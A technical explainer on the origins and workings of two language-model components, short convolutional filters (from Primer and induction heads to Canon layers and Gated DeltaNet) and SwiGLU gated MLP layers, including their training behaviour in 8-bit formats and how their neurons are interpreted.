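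The closest precedent the Primer team names is CvT, a hand-designed vision transformer with separable convolutions in its attention layers. The team doesn't explain why the filters help language models.

### Induction heads

The best explanation came from interpretability research on ordinary transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a story, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

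A single ordinary attention layer can't easily do this. Treat "Dursley" as one token. At the second "Mrs", the head needs to attend to "Dursley", but the key there describes only "Dursley" and doesn't match a query about "Mrs". Attending to the first "Mrs" doesn't help either, because no position can read later tokens, so the value there contains nothing about "Dursley". Transformers solve the problem with two heads in different layers:

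1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about "Mrs" one position forward, into the residual stream at "Dursley".
2. The induction head builds its key at "Dursley" from this enriched stream. The query from the second "Mrs" now matches the key, and the head copies "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly in models with two or more layers, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text. The gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grows from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models form no induction heads and never get much better at using earlier text.

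### The smeared-key experiment

If the first step is only a shift by one position, a model that gets the shift for free should need just one layer. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a hand-made change that they called smeared keys. Each head h has one trainable number αʰ, which sets how much of the previous key to mix into the current one:

new kⱼʰ = σ(αʰ) kⱼʰ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kⱼ₋₁ʰ

When σ(αʰ) is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key from "Mrs", so the head can find "Dursley" directly. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the ability to use earlier text, and deeper models developed it sooner than they did without smeared keys.

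A smeared key is a special case of Primer's filter on the keys, with w₀ = σ(αʰ), w₁ = 1 − σ(αʰ) and w₂ = 0 in every channel of a head. Primer's filters can therefore provide the same shortcut. But the experiment doesn't show how much of Primer's gain comes from this shortcut, and Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models.

Induction may explain only part of the gain. The sequences in Primer's search task average about 32 tokens, with a maximum of 64, so they contain little earlier text to copy. The filters must have helped there in other ways too, perhaps by joining the pieces of words that span several tokens.

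### Canon layers

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) studied short filters more broadly and called them Canon layers. A Canon layer has width 4 and adds its output to the unfiltered signal. It can go before attention or on the queries, keys and values, and before or inside the MLP layer.

A small experiment on copying 500 tokens supports the induction account. A one-layer transformer needed a stream of at least 128 channels, while a two-layer transformer, or a one-layer transformer with Canon layers, copied perfectly with 16.

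On harder tasks, the benefit was larger than one saved layer could explain. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and has to name the item k links from a given start without writing out the steps. An ordinary transformer almost always failed at k = 4, while one with Canon layers was right more than half the time at k = 8. In some runs, the filters made no difference at k = 1 but a large difference at every greater k. Putting them only in the first block recovered little of the gain, so they do more than assemble words from tokens.

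Allen-Zhu proposes that the filters speed up a process in which the model learns in stages, starting with one-link questions, then two-link questions, and so on. Each new stage needs lower layers and earlier positions to keep information that the previous stage could discard. The training signal must reach those positions, and a filter gives it a direct route to neighbouring tokens, whereas attention must first learn where to attend. The learning curves fit this account but are indirect evidence, because they measure accuracy rather than the path of the training signal.

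Filters with fixed random weights also helped, so a model can benefit without learning an exact shift. Random weights that differ between channels mark each earlier position with its own pattern, which later layers can learn to use. Using the same weights for every channel could hurt performance.

In these tests, Canon layers placed before attention and before the MLP layer, with none on the queries, keys and values, outperformed filters placed as in Primer. Allen-Zhu also found that the residual connection around the filter, which Primer lacks, made training faster and more stable.

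Evidence from ordinary text came later. In standard transformers with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain was mostly too small to distinguish from random variation. A later paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026), describes transformers of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. At the largest size, Canon layers raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 60.6% to 62.4%, and the model reached the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer tokens. The models with Canon layers also used less of the standard position encoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters. The large runs also didn't test Primer's placement of the filters by itself.

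### Short convolutions in recurrent layers

Most short convolutions in current language models are in recurrent layers, which many models now use alongside attention. Instead of keeping a key and value for every token, a recurrent layer keeps a memory of fixed size. In a simple version, each token adds the product of its value and key to a memory matrix S, and a query reads the result:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

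output at position t = Sₜqₜ

The factor αₜ makes older entries fade. Without a filter, the layer stores each value with the key from the same position. To record that "Dursley" follows "Mrs", the layer has to store the value from "Dursley" with a key from "Mrs". A filter that shifts the keys by one position does this within a single layer.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) measures the convolution's effect on recall in small models with memories of equal size. Switching on the convolution raised the recall score, where 1 is perfect, by about 0.45, which was more than any other single change. In one model family, the gain fell to about 0.13 when the versions with and without the convolution were tuned separately. Changing the memory's update rule raised the score by about 0.3 without the convolution but only 0.03 with it.

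Allen-Zhu found a similar pattern at up to 8 billion parameters. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that compares each new value with what its memory already returns for that key and writes only the correction. It beat a simpler recurrent layer by up to 1.1 points, averaged over 13 benchmarks, but the gap was at most 0.3 points when both had Canon layers, which mix nearby tokens. Much of the benefit of the more elaborate update may therefore come from this mixing.

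### Where today's filters came from

Allen-Zhu traces the convolutions in Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, and in Gated DeltaNet to H3, an earlier recurrent language model. H3's designers called the component a "shift SSM" (a state-space model, or SSM, is a type of recurrent layer). *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), the DeltaNet paper, also describes the model's filters on queries, keys and values as a generalisation of the shift SSM.

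The Qwen models got these convolutions by adopting Gated DeltaNet. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes how a convolution produces the queries, keys and values in the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5. Qwen3-Next has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, according to *Delta-Matching* (2026). Kimi Linear has the same ratio of recurrent to attention layers. Its recurrent layers build on the gated delta rule, the update used in Gated DeltaNet, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

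| Model or layer | What it filters | Origin of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | The input to the recurrent memory | H3 |
| DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | Queries, keys and values | H3 |
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 | The same, in recurrent layers only | H3, through Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi Linear | The same, in recurrent layers only | Probably H3, through the DeltaNet family |
| Inkling, Marin | Keys (and values in Inkling), plus layer outputs | Unclear |

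Primer is older than H3, but none of these accounts credits Primer or shows whether H3's designers knew of it. Allen-Zhu took the convolution from Mamba and gated linear attention, and learned of Primer only after releasing the first Canon paper. Inkling and Marin appeared after Canon's release and use partly similar placements, but the timing doesn't prove that their developers borrowed the idea. Most likely, Primer's search found a useful component that others later developed independently by hand.

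### Finding a filter's role in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tested whether tools developed for transformers could explain such a filter in a trained model. They used a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. Each prompt introduces three people and stops just before naming the one who receives a gift. For example, if the three are Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and the prompt ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", the correct next word is "Lucas". The model was right on about 96% of these prompts.

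Their main method was resample ablation, a form of patching. They ran the model on a prompt with one name changed, then copied selected activations from that run into a run on the original prompt. If the answer changed, those activations carried relevant information. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. To find where information moved between tokens, the researchers blocked it from moving in every layer, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored, while layer 0 was needed in only 18% of cases.

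In layer 39, the recurrent memory seemed to record each name one token late. Either an earlier layer had already moved the names, or the layer's own convolution was moving them. Patching the whole layer couldn't distinguish the two, because the convolution feeds the recurrent memory and corrupting one corrupts the other. But the convolution's output is a sum with one term for each position it reads, so the researchers could patch the terms separately. At the token after a name, the term from the previous position strongly affected the answer, which showed that the convolution in layer 39 was shifting the names.

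Two further tests supported this finding. ACDC, a program that removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, showed the same shift, and the reduced network it produced still answered 88% of new prompts correctly. The researchers also edited the input to the layer's memory one token after a name, subtracting the average activation for that name and adding the average for another. The model then answered with the new name more than 95% of the time.

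Standard ablation and patching were enough to locate the filter's effect once Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had split the filter by position. They also had to modify a faster, gradient-based method to give separate scores for each token position. Researchers need to separate positions with similar care in transformers with filtered keys and values, because a head that attends to one token also reads some information from the tokens before it, which an attention map alone would not show.

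Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not learn from the tools why the model shifts names. A shift by one position is the first step of induction, but this task doesn't require predicting what followed a name. The layer may be reusing a shift that helps with other text, though the experiments don't test this. They also left open how information moves between tokens before layer 39 and how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer.

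*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) suggests that such filters may not all perform the textbook induction step. The researchers trained small models to recall values from lists of key–value pairs. Mamba and another design, Based, needed their short convolutions to succeed at this task. The researchers corrupted a key, then restored the convolution's output at different positions to see where information about the key had gone. In Based, the information had moved to the matching value, as in an induction head. The same was true of only one of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to some degree. In the other nine, the convolution moved the information past the value to the next key.

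## SwiGLU: a hand-designed gate joined to a search-found function

SwiGLU came from manual experiments, not from a search or a theory. Noam Shazeer of Google, later a co-author of *Primer*, took a gated layer that people had designed in 2016, tried several functions inside it and reported which ones worked, including Swish.

### The gate

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. They wanted a convolutional language model that could compete with LSTMs, the recurrent networks then in general use. LSTMs contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal passes on. The GLU keeps a single sigmoid gate per unit. It also appears in the Evolved Transformer's encoder.

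An earlier design also passed the value being gated through tanh. Dauphin and colleagues left tanh out because its slope is below 1 for every nonzero input, so it shrinks the gradient at each layer. Without tanh, the gradient passes through an open gate almost unchanged.

After 100 hours of training on a collection of nearly a billion words, the GLU network reached a perplexity about 5 points lower than a ReLU network. Dauphin and colleagues also tested a "bilinear" layer, which removes the sigmoid and multiplies two linear projections of the input. A network with no nonlinearity had a perplexity of 115, the bilinear network reached 61, and the GLU network was about 20 points lower than the bilinear one. Multiplication alone therefore accounted for most of GLU's improvement over the linear network.

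### The formula and the narrower layer

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put such gates into the MLP layers of a transformer and replaced the sigmoid with other functions. With Swish, the layer computes:

SwiGLU-MLP(x) = Σᵢ Swish(gᵢ · x) · (wᵢ · x) · uᵢ

Each neuron has gate weights gᵢ, input weights wᵢ and output weights uᵢ. GEGLU and ReGLU use GELU and ReLU in place of Swish.

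A gated neuron has three weight vectors and an ordinary neuron has two, so a gated layer with the same number of neurons is 50% larger and might do better for that reason alone. Shazeer therefore cut the number of neurons in the gated layers by a third. In a model with a residual stream of length 4,096, an ordinary MLP layer with 16,384 neurons has 2 × 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 134 million. A gated layer with as many neurons would have about 201 million, but with 10,923 neurons it has 3 × 4,096 × 10,923, which is also about 134 million.

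### Shazeer's results

Shazeer used the base version of T5, an encoder–decoder transformer with 12 layers in each half and a stream of length 768. The ordinary MLP layers had 3,072 neurons and the gated ones 2,048. Shazeer trained each model for 524,288 steps to fill in missing stretches of web text, then fine-tuned it once on a mixture of language tasks. The table gives the loss on held-out text, average scores on two sets of language-understanding tasks, and the F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering test.

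| MLP layer | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 90.87 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 | 90.79 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 | 90.76 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 90.69 |
| Bilinear (no function) | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 91.06 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 91.18 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 91.12 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 91.03 |

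All five gated layers had a lower loss than any of the three ordinary ones. The task scores are noisier, and many of the differences between gated layers could be chance, since earlier T5 experiments found standard deviations between runs of about 0.2 on GLUE and SQuAD and 0.4 on SuperGLUE. Still, every gated layer beat every ordinary one on SuperGLUE by more than half a point.

Shazeer gave no reason for any of this, and wrote: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

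### How much Swish contributes

SwiGLU's loss is 0.041 lower than the ReLU layer's. The bilinear layer, which has no activation function, accounts for 0.029 of that, about 70%. Applying Swish to one of its two linear projections gives the remaining 0.012, and using GELU instead gives 0.015.

GEGLU, which uses the human-designed GELU, is therefore ahead of SwiGLU by 0.003, a gap too small to mean much. In shorter runs, which Shazeer repeated four times, the gap was 0.002 and the standard deviations were 0.004 for GEGLU and 0.010 for SwiGLU. The 2021 replication by Narang and colleagues also found a gap of 0.003, but with SwiGLU ahead. Among Shazeer's eight layers, Swish without a gate had the highest loss. These results give no reason to think that SwiGLU needed the architecture search, since GELU already existed and performs about as well in a gate.

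Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tested a gated layer with fewer trained weights and reports that the Swish version learned slightly faster than the GELU version, with ReLU somewhat behind. The closed gate in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* has a very different curve from Swish, yet it lowered the loss by only 0.11% in models with 9 million parameters and raised it by only 0.12% in models with 30 million. Both studies used small models.

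The shape of the gate may still matter a little. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out that Swish with β = 0 turns the layer into a pure product (the bilinear layer), while a large β turns it into ReGLU. Since a network can absorb β into its weights, each SwiGLU neuron can end up anywhere between these extremes during training. In Shazeer's table, both extremes did slightly worse than SwiGLU. How well a gate works also depends on the rest of the network. The sigmoid gate clearly beat the bilinear layer in Dauphin's convolutional model but lost to it in Shazeer's transformer.

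### From PaLM to current models

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from April 2022, was an early large model with SwiGLU. Meta then adopted SwiGLU for LLaMA in 2023. *LLaMA* credits PaLM for the choice and gives improved performance as the reason. PaLM had kept the full number of neurons, but LLaMA returned to two-thirds of that number.

Developers at that time had only modest evidence that SwiGLU was better than GELU. For its model BLOOM, the BigScience project trained models with each function on 112 billion tokens, and *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports average scores of 42.95 for SwiGLU and 42.79 for GELU. The team chose GELU because SwiGLU ran more slowly. It then found that the slowdown came mostly from the reduced layer width of 5,456, which doesn't divide evenly among a graphics processor's units, and recommended SwiGLU for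 future models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later estimated that, in a model of only 3.6 million parameters, GELU needs 1.17 times as much computation as SwiGLU to reach the same loss.

Recent changes to SwiGLU mostly limit large activations, for reasons that became clear from a failure in 8-bit training.

### Does multiplication make the layer more expressive?

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, starts from the shape of the functions a layer can build. A ReLU layer with a single input produces a function made of straight segments. A ReGLU neuron multiplies two linear functions of the same input, after applying a ReLU to one of them, so its active part is a parabola. On a short interval of width h, a straight segment approximates a smooth curve with an error proportional to h². A parabola can also match the curvature, which reduces the error to one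 proportional to h³. With n neurons, each interval is about 1/n wide, so doubling the number of neurons divides the error by four for ReLU and by eight for ReGLU.

Queiruga confirmed this by fitting one smooth function with networks of 1 to 50 neurons. The error scaled as the number of parameters raised to the power −2.18 for the ordinary layer and −3.12 for the gated one, close to the predicted −2 and −3. But the advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. On an aircraft-wing data set with five inputs, the exponents were −0.25 and −0.39, and on a house-price data set with eight inputs, both were −0.09. An MLP layer in a language model reads thousands of inputs, and nobody knows whether the functions it must learn are smooth enough to benefit. Queiruga acknowledges that the effect may not dominate in large models.

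The argument also applies to squared ReLU, which is made of parabolas too. If it were the full explanation, SwiGLU and squared ReLU should perform about equally well, but Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that SwiGLU performed better at every size they tested.

Gating also leaves room for fewer neurons at a given parameter count, because it adds a third weight matrix. *ParGLU* (Ge, 2026) splits the weights of each expert in small mixture-of-experts models between SwiGLU neurons and squared-ReLU neurons. An equal split gave a lower loss than SwiGLU alone in all six pairs of runs at 75 and 152 million parameters, by an average of 0.020 and 0.025 respectively. It gave no consistent gain at 30 million. Squared ReLU alone also had a lower loss than SwiGLU alone at 75 million, by 0.016, but Ge ran that comparison only once, and SwiGLU's results varied by 0.026 between runs. Ge suggests that the two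 kinds of neuron combine well because both are roughly quadratic near zero, but admits to not quite understanding why such a simple method works.

### Does gating make training faster?

A different explanation concerns the speed of learning. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, analysed very wide networks with two layers. In such a network the error splits into separate components, and each shrinks at its own rate:

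error after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × initial error

Here η is the learning rate and λ differs between components. The learning rate has to be small enough for the component with the largest λ, which makes the components with small λ slow to train. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest λ to the smallest, therefore determines roughly how many steps training takes.

These rates depend on how much the gradients for different training examples resemble each other. Lyu and colleagues showed that gating multiplies the similarity of two gradients by the similarity of the two inputs:

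similarity with gate ≈ similarity without gate × similarity of inputs

If two examples have a gradient similarity of 0.6 and an input similarity of 0.5, gating reduces the gradient similarity to 0.3. Correcting the network on one example then changes its answer on the other less, and the rates move closer together. For n random inputs of length d, the condition number falls from order n/d to order n/d².

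The theory predicts that an ungated network will learn faster at first, because its largest λ is larger, and that the gated one will overtake it later. Lyu and colleagues observed this in small networks trained on random data and on handwritten digits, though less clearly at higher learning rates. In Shazeer's much larger transformers, SwiGLU was already 0.053 ahead of ReLU in the short runs of 65,536 steps, so any overtaking happened before then.

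The proof covers only two-layer ReLU and ReGLU networks with random inputs, but Lyu and colleagues also measured lower condition numbers after adding gates to a vision transformer and to GPT-2. They found no sign that gated models generalise better. At the same training loss, gated and ungated models had about the same gap between training and test loss.

*Learning Less Is More* (2026) reports that in an ordinary GPT-style model, attention heads in the upper layers can settle on sharp patterns before the lower layers supply useful information. Large outputs from the MLP layers encourage this. At 3% of training, the upper MLP layers' outputs were 55.0% smaller with SwiGLU and 52.4% smaller with GEGLU than with GELU. In the gated models, changing the learning rate of the upper queries and keys to prevent early sharpening brought little further gain, which suggests that the gates had already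 removed much of the problem. The reductions with SwiGLU and GEGLU were nearly equal, which again suggests that the multiplication is responsible rather than Swish.

The faster-training account is the better supported of the two, because researchers have measured signs of faster training in real transformers. Neither account yet predicts how much a gate will help a model of a given size.

### The failure in 8-bit training

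Developers can speed up training by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, but the 8-bit format (FP8) covers a much narrower range. A program therefore multiplies each group of numbers by a scaling factor before rounding them. A common method is to base the factor on values from previous steps, but this fails if a value suddenly becomes much larger.

In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way. Training went well for about 200 billion tokens, twice as long as any earlier FP8 run, and then the loss rose sharply. When they kept only the output of the SwiGLU neurons in 16 bits, the model trained normally, so rounding those values had caused the problem.

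They then followed the weights of a neuron that produced extreme activations. Early in training, its gate weights g and input weights w were almost unrelated. Between 125 and 210 billion tokens the two vectors became strongly correlated and also grew longer. If g and w are equal, both readings have the same value z, and for large positive z the activation is:

z · Swish(z) ≈ z²

When a neuron's two input vectors match, a dot product of 30 with the input gives an activation of about 900, whereas Swish alone would give about 30. SwiGLU is then close to squared ReLU, which is what ReGLU computes when its two vectors match. If the vectors have equal length but point in opposite directions, the activation is about −900.

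Fishman and colleagues trace the alignment to weight decay, a common training rule that pulls all weights towards zero. Training can settle only where the gradient balances this pull. If the gate is almost fully open or fully closed on every input, as it nearly was for this neuron, the balance requires:

w = A g and g = A w

A is a symmetric matrix that depends on the inputs and the training errors. They conclude that w must equal g or −g. But if A swaps two perpendicular vectors, those vectors satisfy both equations without being aligned. The argument therefore explains how alignment can arise but doesn't prove that every such neuron will align. The measured change in the weights is stronger evidence.

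Their fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, gives each neuron its own scaling factor sᵢ, computed from that neuron's largest activation. The program multiplies the input reading by sᵢ before rounding and divides by sᵢ after the last matrix multiplication, so the layer computes the same function apart from rounding. After training, the factors can be merged into the input and output weights with no extra computation. The 8-bit model matched the 16-bit one on standard tests (68.4% against 68.3% on HellaSwag, for example) and trained up to 34% faster. The fix may not be enough for smaller formats. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) added it to 4-bit training, and the gap with 16-bit training still grew with model size.

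Swish only partly explains the failure. GELU and ReLU also grow without limit, so GEGLU and ReGLU neurons with aligned vectors have the same quadratic growth, and the alignment argument doesn't depend on any property specific to Swish. The original sigmoid gate never exceeds 1, which keeps the growth linear. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that replacing Swish with a plain sigmoid made the extreme values much smaller. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that normalising the input of each layer also amplifies extreme values, so the gate is not their only source.

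### Clamping

The same growth causes problems in large mixture-of-experts models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes experts whose activations became extremely large on the first token of certain common two-token phrases. Limiting the size of the weights did not reliably fix this, because SwiGLU can produce large outputs from small weights. The developers preferred to clip the activations directly, which had almost no side effects because normal activations rarely reach the limit.

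*DeepSeek-V4* uses a similar method, SwiGLU clamping, which limits both readings before the neuron multiplies them. If both limits were 10, for example, no activation could exceed 100. *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU with a function that grows more slowly. In models of 7.9 and 124 billion parameters, this function performed about as well as SwiGLU, with fewer sudden jumps in the loss.

Where developers apply a limit matters, because models also rely on some extreme values. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, clipping the residual stream itself at 100 or below made training fail early. The experiments suggest that the network uses a few very large entries to control the scale of the others during normalisation. When the researchers gave the network a separate way to do this, the plain sigmoid gate slightly outperformed SwiGLU. DeepSeek's developers describe the theory behind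 their clamping as an open question.

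## What a single SwiGLU neuron computes and what older tools missed

The passages that activate an ordinary MLP neuron most strongly give a first idea of its role. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two values read from the residual stream, so different pairs of values can produce the same activation. Most tools for interpreting neurons were built before gated layers became the norm, and they record only part of what a gated neuron does.

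### Four combinations of signs

A SwiGLU neuron with gate weights g, input weights w and output weights u adds this vector to the residual stream:

Swish(g · x) · (w · x) · u

The gate reading g · x and the input reading w · x can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

| Gate reading | Swish of the gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
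| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 | Adds 5.28 u |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 | Subtracts 5.28 u |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 | Subtracts 0.81 u |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 | Adds 0.81 u |

When the gate reading is positive, the activation has the same sign as the input reading. When the gate reading is negative, Swish gives a small negative number, so the activation has the opposite sign to the input reading. Two negative readings therefore produce a small positive activation.

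Negative-gate activations are small because Swish never falls below about −0.278, which limits their size to about 0.278 times that of the input reading. With a gate reading of −1, the neuron would need an input reading of nearly −20 to reach 5.28. A list of the neuron's 20 highest activations will usually contain only passages where both readings are positive, and a list of its 20 lowest will usually contain only passages where the gate reading is positive and the input reading is negative. Negative-gate activations can be missing from both lists even if they occur on most tokens.

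Recording only the product also loses information. A gate reading of 0.44 and an input reading of 3 give an activation of 0.81, the same as in the table's last row, where both readings are negative.

The hand-designed gate and the search-found function each cause part of this complication. A ReGLU neuron's activation is zero when the gate reading is negative, because ReLU outputs zero there. The sigmoid gate of Dauphin and colleagues is always positive, so the input reading alone sets the sign. Multiplication is therefore enough to give a neuron large negative activations, and the two weaker cases come from the dip in Swish. GELU also dips below zero, to about −0.17, so a GEGLU neuron has all four cases too.

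Large negative activations can mislead a researcher even without the dip. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. Its positive activations can then come only from pairs of negative readings. An automatically written description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

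### Classes based on the angles between weights

The angles between a gated neuron's three weight vectors give some idea of its role, even without running the model on text. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured these angles for every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The two Gemma models use GEGLU and the other ten use SwiGLU. The calculation took less than a minute per model.

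They used the cosine of each angle, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between input and output weights determines whether a neuron adds more of what it reads or removes it. For the gate and output weights, only the size of the cosine matters, because of a symmetry in the formula. Reversing both w and u changes nothing:

(−w · x) · (−u) = (w · x) · u

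Any neuron can therefore be written in two equivalent ways, and the cosine between g and u has opposite signs in the two.

Gerstner and Schütze treated cosines between −0.5 and 0.5 as near zero, which gives six classes. The table's last column shows each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Class | Input and output weights | Gate and output weights | Share |
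|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | 54.6% |

Suppose one direction in the stream stands for "the next word is *review*". An enrichment neuron detects this direction and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron detects it and subtracts some. In a conditional enrichment neuron, the gate reads something else, such as whether a verb should come next, and the neuron strengthens "review" only if the gate is open. A proportional change neuron detects "review" with its gate, then adds or subtracts it in proportion to an unrelated input reading. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither its gate nor its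 input reads.

Gerstner and Schütze call 0.5 a relatively permissive threshold, but it is far above chance, because the cosine between two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction they also read, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, as many as half of all neurons wrote to a direction they also read.

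In all 12 models, conditional enrichment dominated the early-middle layers, and the last layers shifted towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", as a first step in recalling facts. The cosines are mostly well below 1, so a typical neuron writes something related to what it reads rather than an exact copy, which fits this idea. But they ran no ablations to test it.

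Studies of older models found a different pattern. In GPT-2, which uses ungated GELU neurons, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons whose output opposes their input sit mostly in the earlier layers. Voita and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of OPT, a ReLU model, that detect a specific token and then suppress it. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are structured quite differently inside from older ones. The difference may be real, but the comparison doesn't show that gating caused it, because the models also differ in training data, age and other design choices. The OPT study also identified its neurons from their activations, not their weights, so it may have found a different group than a search based on weights would. Isolating the effect of gating would require training two models that differ only in the gate.

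### Two checks for one concept

In most of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze measured, the gate and input weights are nearly perpendicular. In several neurons that they examined closely, the two readings still concerned the same concept, even though perpendicular weights might suggest unrelated ones. They call this pattern double checking.

In their two-dimensional geometric example, the gate weights are (1, 0) and the input weights are (0, 1). The two are perpendicular, but the vector (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with both. If (1, 1) stands for a concept, each weight vector partly detects it.

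Using two different weight vectors makes the neuron more precise. If both were (1, 0), it would respond strongly wherever the first coordinate is large and positive, whatever the second. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), a strong positive response requires both coordinates to be positive, which limits it to a quarter of the plane instead of half. The neuron also responds weakly and positively where both coordinates are negative, because Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs.

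In layer 29 of OLMo-7B, for example, one neuron's gate and input weights have a cosine similarity of −0.03, yet both respond to signs that a word for a place is coming, such as "here". The neuron's output promotes "there", and its strongest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens came after "here or", where the next word was "there".

A mismatch between the two readings can also be informative. In another neuron, the gate and input weights both respond to cities. Gerstner and Schütze think that when the gate responds to "Paris" but the input reading doesn't also indicate a city, the neuron promotes other meanings, such as the French government. An ungated neuron can't make this distinction because it has only one reading.

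Because of double checking, in which two perpendicular vectors represent the same concept, a neuron labelled "conditional" may have no separate condition. The 2025 paper chose its six main case studies only from neurons whose output strongly favours or suppresses a few tokens. These were about 0.5% of OLMo-7B's neurons, almost all of them in the final layers. Polysemantic neurons and neurons in earlier layers may be much harder to describe.

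### The "again" neuron

The most detailed example of the four sign cases is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, written 31.9634 because layers are numbered from zero. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) studied it in *GLUScope*, using a tool of the same name that sorts a neuron's activations by sign case before listing examples.

They first compared its weights with the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token. The output weights pointed towards "again" and a few similar tokens, while the gate and input weights both pointed away from "again". Because the gate and input weights were similar, the researchers expected the two readings to agree in sign on most tokens and the activation to be mostly positive. They then ran the model on 45,734 texts, about 20 million tokens in all:

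| Gate reading | Input reading | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | Typical next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 15% together with the third row | 3.48 | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | An adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | 15% together with the first row | Not stated | No clear pattern |
| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | Often "again" |

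The readings had opposite signs on at least two thirds of tokens, so the expectation was wrong. The cosine between the gate and input weights is about 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees. If the weights were at this angle and the stream vectors pointed in random directions, the readings would have opposite signs on only about a quarter of tokens. Real stream vectors are far from random, so we can't tell from the weights alone how often each case occurs.

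Only the case with two negative readings has an obvious link to "again". Suppose the text has reached "once", which is often followed by "again". Earlier layers have already put some of the "again" direction into the stream. Both weight vectors point away from that direction, so both readings are negative. Swish turns the gate reading into a small negative number, and multiplying this by the negative input reading gives a small positive activation. The neuron then adds its output vector, which raises the score of "again" further.

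These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the unexplained ones reached 3.48. A list of the strongest positive activations would therefore start with unexplained ones, such as a passage where the neuron fires on "door" and the next word is "often". One reading can still be strong when the activation is small. Swish can't go below −0.278, so an activation of 1.58 in this case needs an input reading of about −5.7 or lower.

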